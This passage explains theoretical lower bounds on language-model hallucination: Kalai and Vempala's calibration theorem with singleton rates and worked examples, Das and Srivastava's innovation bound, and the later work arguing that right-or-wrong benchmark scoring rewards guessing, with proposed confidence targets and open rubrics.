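Mis = ½ Σ |*p̄*(*y*) − *g*(*y*)|,

where the sum runs over all statements. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are only eight statements. Three are facts (A, B and C), with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the other five are false. The table compares four possible models.

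| Model | A | B | C | Each falsehood | Hallucination rate | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the source exactly | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Treats all statements except A alike | 1/2 | 1/14 | 1/14 | 1/14 | 36% | 0 |
| Treats all statements alike | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 62.5% | 0 |
| Generates only A and B, equally often | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated and never hallucinates, so calibration alone does not force a model to produce falsehoods. But if the training data contains A and B but not C, a learning algorithm could produce this model only by luck, because nothing in the data distinguishes C from the five falsehoods.

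A model rarely gives two statements exactly the same probability, so Kalai and Vempala also group statements with similar probabilities into a chosen number of bins, each holding about the same share of the model's output. The theorem holds for any number of bins, but the measured miscalibration depends on that number.

This definition applies to statements, whereas most earlier work on language models measured the calibration of token probabilities. Kalai and Vempala show why the difference matters using old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are calibrated at the token level, but they mostly produce gibberish, so they make few plausible false claims. Grouping all wordings of a statement together avoids this problem but makes calibration too hard to compute for many real models.

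A base model can reasonably be expected to be roughly calibrated. Pretraining reduces a model's average prediction error, and simple corrections can make any miscalibrated predictor both calibrated and more accurate, so a thoroughly trained model should have little miscalibration left to correct. Kalai and Vempala also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The measurements are only indirect support, because confidence in an exam answer is different from the probability of generating a statement without a prompt.

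### The bound and its proof

Let *g*(*H*) be the hallucination rate and MF the singleton rate (from "monofact"). Under the conditions above, Kalai and Vempala prove that for any learning algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*g*(*H*) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−*s*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*).

The probability is taken over the random choice of facts and training documents. The last two terms are margins of error. One becomes small when facts are very sparse, and the other when the training data is large. The bound holds for any algorithm, so a better network design or more computing power cannot remove it.

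The proof uses the set *U* of all statements absent from the training data. Every falsehood belongs to *U*, because the training data contains only facts. The missing mass is *p*(*U*), the total frequency of the unseen facts in the source.

First, a calibrated model must give *U* about as much probability as the source does. If calibration is perfect, *g*(*U*) equals *p̄*(*U*), the probability of *U* after averaging the source's probabilities within groups. Averaging can move probability from unseen statements to seen ones only if they share a group. There are so few seen facts relative to unseen statements that the expected loss from *U* is at most e^(−*s*). A miscalibrated model can give *U* less probability than *p̄*(*U*), but the difference is at most Mis.

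Next, almost all of the probability that the model gives to *U* must go to falsehoods. The model has only the training data to guide it, and by regularity every statement in *U* is equally likely to be true given that data. Because facts are so sparse, each statement's chance of being true is at most e^(−*s*). On average, then, at most a fraction e^(−*s*) of the model's guesses in *U* will be true, whether it concentrates on a few statements or spreads its guesses over billions.

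These two steps show that the hallucination rate falls short of *p*(*U*) − Mis by at most 2e^(−*s*) on average. Kalai and Vempala turn this into a probability bound with Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds *k* times its average with probability at most 1/*k*. The shortfall therefore exceeds 3e^(−*s*)/δ with probability at most 2δ/3.

The last step replaces the missing mass, which nobody can observe, with the singleton rate. This requires the square-root margin and fails with probability at most δ/3. The two failure probabilities add up to δ.

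### A worked example

Suppose that a million training documents each state one fact, that 200,000 of those facts are singletons, and that there are a million falsehoods for every fact. We want 99% confidence, so δ = 0.01. The singleton rate is 20%. The sparsity term is 3 × 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0003, and the sampling term is √(6 ln(600) / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0062. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is

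0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 = 0.1935.

At least 19% of the documents the model generates contain a falsehood. The table shows how this minimum changes as the inputs change.

| Change from the example | Guaranteed minimum hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 19.4% |
| Miscalibration of 0.05 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 documents with 2,000 singletons | 13.8% |
| 1,000 falsehoods per fact | none |
| 1,000 falsehoods per fact, 90% confidence | 16.5% |

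With only 1,000 falsehoods per fact, the sparsity term at 99% confidence is 30 percentage points, so the formula gives a negative number. The guarantee disappears only because Markov's inequality gives a loose bound. The expected shortfall is still at most 0.2 points, so the negative number doesn't mean that the model is likely to do well.

The floor is also a minimum, not a prediction of how often a model will hallucinate. A model that generates every plausible statement with equal probability is perfectly calibrated, but in this example it would hallucinate almost all the time. Real models can exceed the floor for many reasons, including errors in their training text and failures to learn what it contains.

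### Models that stay below the singleton rate

The simplest way to avoid falsehoods is to repeat the training data. In the worked example, a model that only does this assigns no probability to unseen facts, even though they make up about 20% of new documents from the source. Its miscalibration is therefore at least about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate in the formula and leaves no floor on the rate of false statements. The last model in the table of eight statements is a small version of this. The missing mass and the miscalibration there are both 0.25, the frequency of C.

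Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study this escape in the same framework. They define a model's innovation rate as *g*(*U*), the probability that it generates something absent from its training data. If there are at most *K* possible facts, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

*g*(*H*) ≥ *g*(*U*) × (1 − *K*/(δ|*U*|)),

where |*U*| is the number of unseen statements. In the worked example, *K*/|*U*| is about one in a million, so at least 99.99% of what the model invents is false. This result doesn't require calibration. It shows that calibration matters in the original theorem mainly because it forces a model to go beyond its training data. In this setting, the only sure way to avoid hallucination is never to do so.

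A model can also avoid falsehoods by saying very little. Kalai and Vempala describe one that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise generates text normally, so it hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its prediction error per document exceeds the original model's by at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, which is small for a long document. A model can therefore have a very low prediction error and rarely hallucinate. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to calibrated predictors. Answering "I don't know" also avoids falsehoods and is more useful, but a base model seldom does this because ordinary documents rarely contain such admissions.

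These examples show why the title "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" limits the claim to calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. They expect developers to reduce hallucination in post-training, making models somewhat less calibrated.

They also prove that no general lower bound on the hallucination rate of nearly calibrated models can be much higher than the singleton rate. Their proof uses an algorithm that memorizes the training set. It divides probability MF equally among all unseen statements and the remaining 1 − MF equally among the facts it has seen. Only unseen statements can be false, so its hallucination rate is at most MF. With probability at least 1 − δ, its miscalibration is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/*n*), or about 0.007 in the worked example.

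The algorithm would be a terrible language model because it mentions the most famous fact in the corpus no more often than a fact that appeared once. But it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more than 20% of the time, so a theorem that assumes only calibration couldn't establish a minimum hallucination rate much higher than 20%.

### What singletons do and don't measure

The false statements in the theorem come from the probability that the model gives to statements it was not trained on. Singletons appear only in the last step of the proof, as an estimate of the missing mass. They are in the training data, and the model may recall all of them perfectly. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, the theorem does not imply that the model will give false answers about those particular people.

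The memorizing algorithm stores every singleton, and every singleton it generates is true. It still hallucinates about 20% of the time in the worked example because it assigns that much probability to statements outside its training data.

Singletons and unseen facts are different groups with different total frequencies. In the toy corpus, singletons account for about 3.5% of new mentions and unseen facts for 2.6%. The singleton rate estimates the unseen facts' share.

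The number of singletons can change without changing how much the model has missed. If someone adds an exact copy of every document to the training set, no singletons remain, but the copies contain no new facts, and unseen facts are just as likely as before to appear in the next document. The singleton rate is no longer a valid estimate of that likelihood, because the documents are no longer independent draws.

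The theorem does not explain most of the evidence on rare facts. In the theorem, the floor depends on the missing mass, and a model could perfectly recall any fact in its training data, whether the fact appeared once or a thousand times. The theorem therefore cannot explain why accuracy keeps rising between ten relevant documents and ten thousand, or why a small model trained on one biography per person correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about those people. Such failures of learning can add to the hallucination rate, but the theorem would hold even if they never occurred.

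The theorem and the experiments are still related, because both kinds of error should be common where facts are rare. A subject area with many singletons probably also has many facts that appear two or five times, and many that never appear. If a model hallucinates often in that area, we can't tell from the error rate alone whether it failed to learn what was in the corpus or made up facts that weren't there.

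### How well the assumptions hold

Kalai and Vempala defend most of their simplifications by arguing that if a calibrated model hallucinates even with perfect data from an unchanging world, it is unlikely to do better with real data, which contains errors, goes out of date and is full of duplicates. The argument works well for errors, since false statements in the training text give a model more falsehoods to repeat.

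The argument from ideal conditions works less well for independence, because the Good–Turing estimate depends on independence and removing duplicate pages breaks it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that corpus makers kept only one mention of each fact in the toy corpus. All 763,000 remaining mentions would be singletons, so the singleton rate would be 100%, but the missing facts would still make up only 2.6% of new mentions in the original source. The argument still supports the claim that calibrated models hallucinate, but it doesn't justify using the singleton rate of a real, filtered corpus as a numerical minimum.

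Kalai and Vempala limit each document to one fact partly for convenience, and say they could extend the framework to documents containing sets of facts with more notation. However, they acknowledge that having several facts in one document might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their lower bounds would not apply. They also consider only text generated without a prompt, whereas most people ask questions. A prompt that contains the relevant facts can make hallucination unnecessary, while a question about something that doesn't exist can make it much more likely.

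Regularity is the hardest condition to satisfy, because patterns in the training data make some unseen statements much more likely than others. If a person eats the same lunch at the same place every day, for example, a model could correctly guess what she ate on a day that nobody wrote about. One fact can also imply another. If Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, she has eaten at Salumeria, and a model can state this truthfully even if no document does.

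Kalai and Vempala allow for mild patterns by letting the most likely unseen statement be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one, with a similar allowance for its expected frequency. The sparsity term then becomes 3*r*e^(−*s*)/δ. Birthdays require this version because once the training data gives a person's birthday, every other date for that person is certainly false. If the data covers half of the people, *r* is about 2. For full dates of birth within a known century, the sparsity term at 99% confidence is about 1.6 percentage points. For birthdays without the year, which have only 364 false alternatives, it is over 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing at that level of confidence. As in the worked example, this failure comes from Markov's inequality, and the model's guesses would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

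Strong patterns are a bigger problem, because *r* becomes too large for the bound to be useful when people's habits are very predictable. Kalai and Vempala accept this and add that models may hallucinate less about such people.

The condition has two parts. One makes all unseen statements equally likely to be true, and the other gives them the same expected frequency in the source. Das and Srivastava show that with only the first part, the sparsity term in Kalai and Vempala's bound is multiplied by *n*. In the worked example, the term would be 300, far above the maximum hallucination rate of 1. Keeping it below one percentage point would require about 30 billion falsehoods per fact. Das and Srivastava remove the factor of *n* without assuming the second part, but their bound in terms of the missing mass is weaker by a factor of *K* + 1. With a million facts, a 20% missing mass would add almost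 nothing to the bound. Their bound in terms of the innovation rate doesn't have this weakness.

Kalai and Vempala also note that their framework defines a fact as any statement the source could produce and counts everything else as a hallucination. If the source were Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain would count as false. They say they could define facts separately from the source without changing the results, but this would require more notation.

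The basic argument holds despite these problems. If a model can't tell unseen facts from falsehoods, and it generates unseen statements about as often as its source does, most of those statements will be false. The exact rate depends much more on the assumptions. Nobody has a list of all plausible statements or knows how far a large model is from calibration in this sense, so the formula can't give a reliable rate for a commercial model.

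### References and other exemptions

The bound can apply separately to different kinds of facts, with slightly larger margins of error. This matters because a corpus may cover one kind almost completely and another hardly at all. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's meals state a fact that appears nowhere else. A calibrated model would then hallucinate in about half of the meal posts it generates.

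Kalai and Vempala expect references to books and articles to be different, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, an institutional web page and several indexes. A simple calculation supports this. If all facts of some kind are equally common, with *m* expected mentions each, the missing mass is approximately e^(−*m*), which is 13.5% for two mentions, 0.7% for five and 0.005% for ten. Kalai and Vempala make an exception for very recent publications, which may not have reached the indexes yet.

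The preprint's abstract exempts facts that tend to appear "more than once", which Kalai and Vempala changed to "repeatedly" in the published version. The later wording is more accurate because facts that average two mentions can still leave a substantial missing mass. The exemption also applies to kinds of facts rather than individual ones. In the toy corpus, hundreds of thousands of facts appear more than once, but a calibrated model trained on it would still invent others.

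Models do invent references, however, and the paper mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting fictitious court cases from a chatbot. If references are common in the training data, the theorem can't explain these inventions. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because a model has to store much other information besides titles. The training experiments point to other possible causes, including too few exposures and too little variety in wording.

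A database built entirely from the training data could help a model that has seen a reference but failed to learn it. It would not contain the answer to a question about a meal that nobody wrote down, although a model could use the lack of a match as a reason not to guess.

Kalai and Vempala also exempt hallucinations about a document the user has supplied, because a model could in principle check its statements against the text. They exempt systematic facts too, since a model can work these out from a rule, whereas a book title it makes up is almost certainly fictitious. Kalai and Vempala think language models may be able to learn which statements they can safely construct and which they would have to have seen.

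## The version with questions and abstention, and what evaluations reward

Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not cover users' questions or answers such as "I don't know". The two researchers worked with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI to extend the theory to both. They released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

They argue that a base model produces false answers wherever it can't tell true answers from false ones, and that these errors persist through post-training partly because most tests of language models reward guessing. They support the claim about base models with a theorem, and the claim about tests with a simple calculation, a review of ten benchmarks and, in the later version, an experiment with four commercial models.

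The mathematics of rare facts hardly changed between the versions. Kalai and colleagues' proof for the *Nature* paper has the same steps and constants as the preprint's, although the theorem about arbitrary facts is now Theorem 3 instead of Theorem 2. The new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, emphasizes the tests.

### From generating statements to recognizing them

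The proof compares a language model's usual task with the simpler task of labeling statements valid or invalid. Half of the test statements come from the model's error-free source, and the other half are drawn at random from all plausible false statements. Any language model can act as a classifier by labeling a statement valid when it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements.

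Let err be the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_class the share of test statements that it labels wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_class − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term measures miscalibration. If *A* is the set of statements above the threshold, δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to *A* and the frequency of *A* in the source.

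The factor of 2 is easiest to see for a false statement that the classifier labels valid. False statements share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The model generates the mislabeled statement with probability above 1/|*E*|, so the statement adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Suppose the valid statements that the classifier rejects, which are those below the threshold, make up 20% of the source. They then make up 10% of the test, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. A calibrated model also gives 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can take up only a little of that 20%, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must go to false statements.

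Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training text covers 800 of them. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The table applies the formula to five possible models.

| Model | Classifier's error rate | δ | Minimum from the formula | Actual rate of false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the 800 and spreads 20% of its probability over all dates for the other 200 people | 10% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
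| Repeats only the 800 | 10% | 0.2 | none | 0% |
| Knows all 1,000 | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always generates "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |
| Gives every statement the same probability | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) run similar checks in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. They give δ = 0 for a model that picks at random from its training data, which is correct only if that data contains every valid statement. In the example above, the training data lacks 200 valid statements, so the model that repeats its training data has a δ of 0.2.

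### Why pretraining pushes δ toward zero

The formula would be of little use for understanding real models if δ were usually large. Kalai and Vempala had already argued that pretraining should leave little miscalibration, and the argument is more exact for δ.

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p̂*(*x*) over statements *x* from the source, where *p̂*(*x*) is the model's probability for *x*. Suppose that we multiply the probability of every statement in *A* by the same factor *s*, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to one. Writing *p*(*A*) for the frequency of *A* in the source, the new loss is

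*L*(*s*) = *L*(1) − *p*(*A*) ln *s* + ln(1 − *p̂*(*A*) + *s* *p̂*(*A*)).

The slope of this function at *s* = 1 is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), and its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slightly larger or smaller *s* gives a lower loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. For example, a model might give 90% of its probability to statements that make up only 80% of the source. Multiplying the probabilities of those statements by about 0.44, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would bring their share down to 80% and reduce the loss.

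The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment and training finds it. In the example, correcting a δ of 0.1 lowers the loss by only about 0.06 bits per statement, so a model could remain somewhat miscalibrated without much higher loss.

The loss in the argument is also an average over the whole source, not over the training text. A model trained on the same text many times can lower its training loss by memorizing that text and giving almost no probability to anything else, which makes δ larger. The argument therefore fits training runs that use most text only once.

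An auditor could estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and the model's own outputs exceed the threshold. Requiring a small δ is weaker than requiring the calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because only the total above a single threshold has to match.

### The theorem for arbitrary facts

In the version with prompts, each training example is a question and a response, and the error rate is an average over questions. The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data sometimes gives "I don't know" in place of the correct answer, and that response never counts as an error.

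A singleton is now a question that appears exactly once with an answer, however often it appears with "I don't know". The singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where min|*E_c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

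The main step of the proof concerns questions that the training data never answers. Nothing in the data depends on their correct answers, so we can imagine choosing those answers after training. Suppose such a question asks for a person's birthday, and the classifier accepts *k* of the 365 possible dates. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − *k*/365 and accepts a wrong one with average probability *k*/365. The test contains true and false answers in equal shares, so the classifier is wrong half the time whatever *k* is. Doubling its error rate gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

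For birthdays without the year, there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.55 percentage points. The table shows the guaranteed minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model when the singleton rate is 20%.

| Training examples about birthdays | Sampling term, in percentage points | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | 15.3% |
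| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 18.9% |

*N* counts only examples of the kind in question, so even a very large corpus may fall in the upper rows for a narrow kind of fact.

At the same 99% confidence, the earlier theorem gave no guarantee for birthdays without the year, because its margin for lucky guesses exceeded 100 points. The new proof reduces that margin to about half a point by treating each person's birthday as a separate random draw, so that luck averages out over many people. But its sampling term is larger, at 11.8 points with a million examples, compared with 0.6 in the earlier theorem.

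The preprint's introduction states the result more loosely, saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The minimum given by the theorem is slightly below 20%, even with unlimited data.

As with the earlier theorem, an algorithm that memorizes its training data shows that the minimum can't be raised much. The version by Kalai and colleagues picks at random among the possible answers to questions it hasn't seen answered. It is perfectly calibrated in their sense, and with 99% probability its error rate is at most

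sr − sr/(max|*E_c*| + 1) + 13/√*N*.

For birthdays with a 20% singleton rate and a billion examples, this is just under 20%, about one point above the guaranteed minimum.

Abstention does little to help a calibrated base model, as the algorithm's use of "I don't know" shows. When asked about a person who is absent from its training data, the algorithm gives that answer as often as writers in the source do for the same question. If the source nearly always supplies a date, so does the algorithm, even though nothing in its training data indicates which date is right.

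### Questions that users ask

The guarantee averages over questions that come up as often as they do in training, so it is a poor guide to the errors any particular user will meet. In the toy corpus described earlier, unseen facts make up 2.6% of new mentions but 24% of the million facts. A model that recalled everything it had seen and guessed the rest would be wrong about 2.6% of the time when facts come up as often as they do in the corpus. A user who picked evenly from the million facts would get wrong answers about nine times as often.

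Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts don't follow the training distribution, and suggest that error rates may then be even higher. That is likely for people who ask about minor officials or distant relatives, but people who ask mostly about celebrities could see fewer errors than the theorem's average. The theorem doesn't determine the rate in either case, because it doesn't account for what users ask.

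### Errors that have nothing to do with rarity

The reduction to classification also covers errors on systematic facts. A model may be unable to represent the rule that separates right answers from wrong ones, and more examples won't fix that.

Trigram models, which predict each word from only the previous two, are a clear case. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives them the same completion probabilities. If the two prompts are equally common, its error rate is at least one half.

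A similar problem may explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counts the letters reliably.

Some tasks are too hard for any practical computer. A model that can't break a secure cipher can't distinguish a correct decryption from a wrong one, and the formula implies that a calibrated model will produce wrong decryptions nearly every time it is supposed to give an answer. Kalai and colleagues also list mistakes in the training text and unfamiliar kinds of prompts as causes of error. A high error rate alone therefore doesn't show that the facts were rare.

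### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guesses

Developers can still teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. In a talk about the work by Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The researchers say hallucination persists partly because of how most benchmarks score answers.

Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *q* of being right therefore earns *q* points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so abstaining never gives the best expected score.

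OpenAI's post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first. Subtracting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. Subtracting a full point would put both models below a model that declined every question.

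Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. They took eight from two widely used leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam because both were influential.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level questions | multiple choice | none |
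| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | multiple choice | none |
| IFEval | following instructions about length, format and so on | automatic checks | none |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | match with the reference answer | none |
| WildBench | replies to real users' requests | ten-point scale | partial |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | multiple choice or exact match | none |
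| MATH, level 5 | competition mathematics | match with the reference answer | none |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | multiple choice | none |
| SWE-bench | repairing software | the repair passes tests | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | difficult questions from dozens of fields | multiple choice or match with the reference answer | none |

Even WildBench may reward bluffing. Its scale gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, which also rewards bluffing.

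The review shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects what models do. Benchmark scores affect models only indirectly, if developers choose training methods and models that raise the scores. OpenAI accepts in its post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics or programming, so a habit of guessing on them would have to carry over to questions about obscure people. That is plausible, but the review doesn't test it.

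### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

With this penalty, an answer that has a probability *q* of being right earns, on average,

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

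This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so a model gets the best score by following the instruction. The table shows the average score for answers at different levels of confidence.

| Target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
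| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.

The American SAT once penalized wrong answers, as have some Indian entrance exams. Hallucination researchers have also studied such penalties, but mostly without telling the model about them. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated so that one model can adjust how often it abstains and score best at every penalty level. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best when the penalty is high, while one that rarely abstains scores best when it is low.

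They call this ability behavioral calibration. A tester can measure it by comparing a model's correct and wrong answers at several targets. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, which avoids replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

### Open rubrics and the objections to them

The later version of the work calls an evaluation with stated scoring rules an open rubric. In a closed rubric, the model doesn't know how the evaluator will score its answers. The lecture notes by Kalai and colleagues describe tests of both kinds of rubric on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the code for the *Nature* paper, these tests use all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

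The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. They ran each model twice on a question and kept the first answer if the model judged that the two answers agreed. Otherwise, they replaced it with "I don't know". This should catch cases like DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but not a mistake that a model repeats.

The check made all four models abstain more and hallucinate less, but it also removed some correct answers, which lowered their accuracy. The check lowered the models' scores under a closed rubric and raised them under an open one. Telling the models that abstention would earn partial credit also made all of them abstain more.

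This is good evidence that the choice of rubric can decide whether a method for reducing hallucination looks like an improvement. Part of the result was inevitable, because a check that only replaces answers with "I don't know" can never raise an accuracy score. The experiment changed the prompts and scoring of already trained models, so it can't show whether training for open rubrics would make models hallucinate less in ordinary use.

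Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests would not remove the need for open rubrics, because hundreds of other tests would still reward guessing. They imagine two models that are identical except that, when unsure, one says so and the other guesses. The model that guesses ranks higher on nearly every leaderboard, however well the other does on a specialist hallucination test. They therefore want established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, to adopt confidence targets.

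A fixed penalty sets the same confidence threshold for every use, though it may be simpler than a stated target. The lecture notes mention an evaluation that Anthropic used in 2026, which gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, a model should guess whenever it is more than 50% confident, which is too low a threshold for some uses. A wrong birthday is harmless in small talk, but it could matter a great deal if a hospital uses it to check a patient's identity.

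No benchmark can set the right penalty for every situation, but Kalai and colleagues argue that even arbitrary or random targets are useful if the instructions state them, because the model has to learn to adjust its caution. That argument works for a benchmark, but in ordinary use people rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions penalties, so developers would still have to choose its default level of caution.

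Better search tools don't remove the incentive either. When a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess.

More basically, the scoring rule works only if a model can judge how likely its answers are to be right. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right half of the time, it will keep giving them even when the confidence target is 0.9, and lose 4 points per question on average. The penalty gives developers a reason to fix this but no method. OpenAI's post argues that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

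Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that correct, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. An answer can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. A biography with one wrong date is much better than an entirely fictional one, but both count as errors in their theory. "Sometime in autumn" would be a truthful and fairly informative answer about Kalai's birthday, yet it would get no credit on a benchmark that requires an exact date.

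## In what sense hallucination is inevitable

A model that says "I don't know" often enough can avoid false answers, yet several well-known papers conclude, in different senses, that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a minimum error rate for calibrated base models. Das and Srivastava's bound applies to any model that produces statements absent from its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. Other results, from the theory of computation, show that every computer program gets some questions wrong, but they don't establish how often anyone would ask those questions.

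### Models that say new things

The bound from Das and Srivastava, introduced earlier, depends on the innovation rate *g*(*U*), which is how often a model generates statements outside its training data. With at most *K* facts and |*U*| unseen statements, all equally likely to be true, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

*g*(*H*) ≥ *g*(*U*) × (1 − *K*/(δ|*U*|)).

The proof resembles the second step of Kalai and Vempala's. Each unseen statement is true with probability at most *K*/|*U*|, so the expected share of true statements among the model's inventions is also at most *K*/|*U*|. By Markov's inequality, the actual share exceeds *K*/(δ|*U*|) with probability at most δ.

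For example, suppose there are 100,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, and a model generates an unseen statement 5% of the time. With δ = 0.01, *K*/(δ|*U*|) is 0.01, so at least 4.95% of the model's output is false.

The table compares this bound with Kalai and Vempala's, which Das and Srivastava restate in terms of the missing mass as *p*(*U*) − Mis − 2*K*/(δ|*U*|). The numbers come from the example, where the missing mass is 20%.

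| Model | Innovation rate | Miscalibration | Minimum from calibration | Minimum from innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% | 0 | 18% | 19.8% |
| Invents less often than the source produces new facts | 5% | 0.15 | 3% | 4.95% |
| The same, but also repeats famous facts too often | 5% | 0.30 | none | 4.95% |
| Only repeats its training data | 0% | 0.20 | none | none |

Giving up calibration reduces hallucination only if it makes the model invent fewer statements. The third model repeats famous facts too often, which makes it less calibrated than the second, so Kalai and Vempala's formula no longer guarantees any errors. But the model still invents statements 5% of the time and is no better at separating true ones from false ones.

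Das and Srivastava also prove that a calibrated model must innovate whenever there is missing mass. In that case some unseen fact has a positive frequency, and a calibrated model gives that fact the average frequency of its group, which can't be zero. A model can't hallucinate without innovating, because the training data in this setting contains only facts.

A further bound holds with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, or 99.99% in the example, but it guarantees a hallucination rate of only *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1), or about one in two million. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements mostly produces falsehoods, and one that concentrates it on a few has probably picked false ones. The bound is useful for showing that some hallucination occurs, but it gives almost no information about how much.

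Like Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the bound doesn't cover systematic facts, such as sums that a model can work out. Under the definition of innovation, a paraphrase of a training sentence also counts as new. To allow for this, Das and Srivastava tried a version in which a sentence is new only if its measured similarity to every training sentence is below 0.95.

The researchers tested both versions on simple models that were trained on 2,350 customer reviews and predict each word from the one to six words before it. They and four language models judged whether the generated texts could be reviews, and the share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about false statements, because the judges assessed whether a text looked like a review, not whether it was true. Some of the agreement also comes from the design, since a text copied from the training data is a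 real review.

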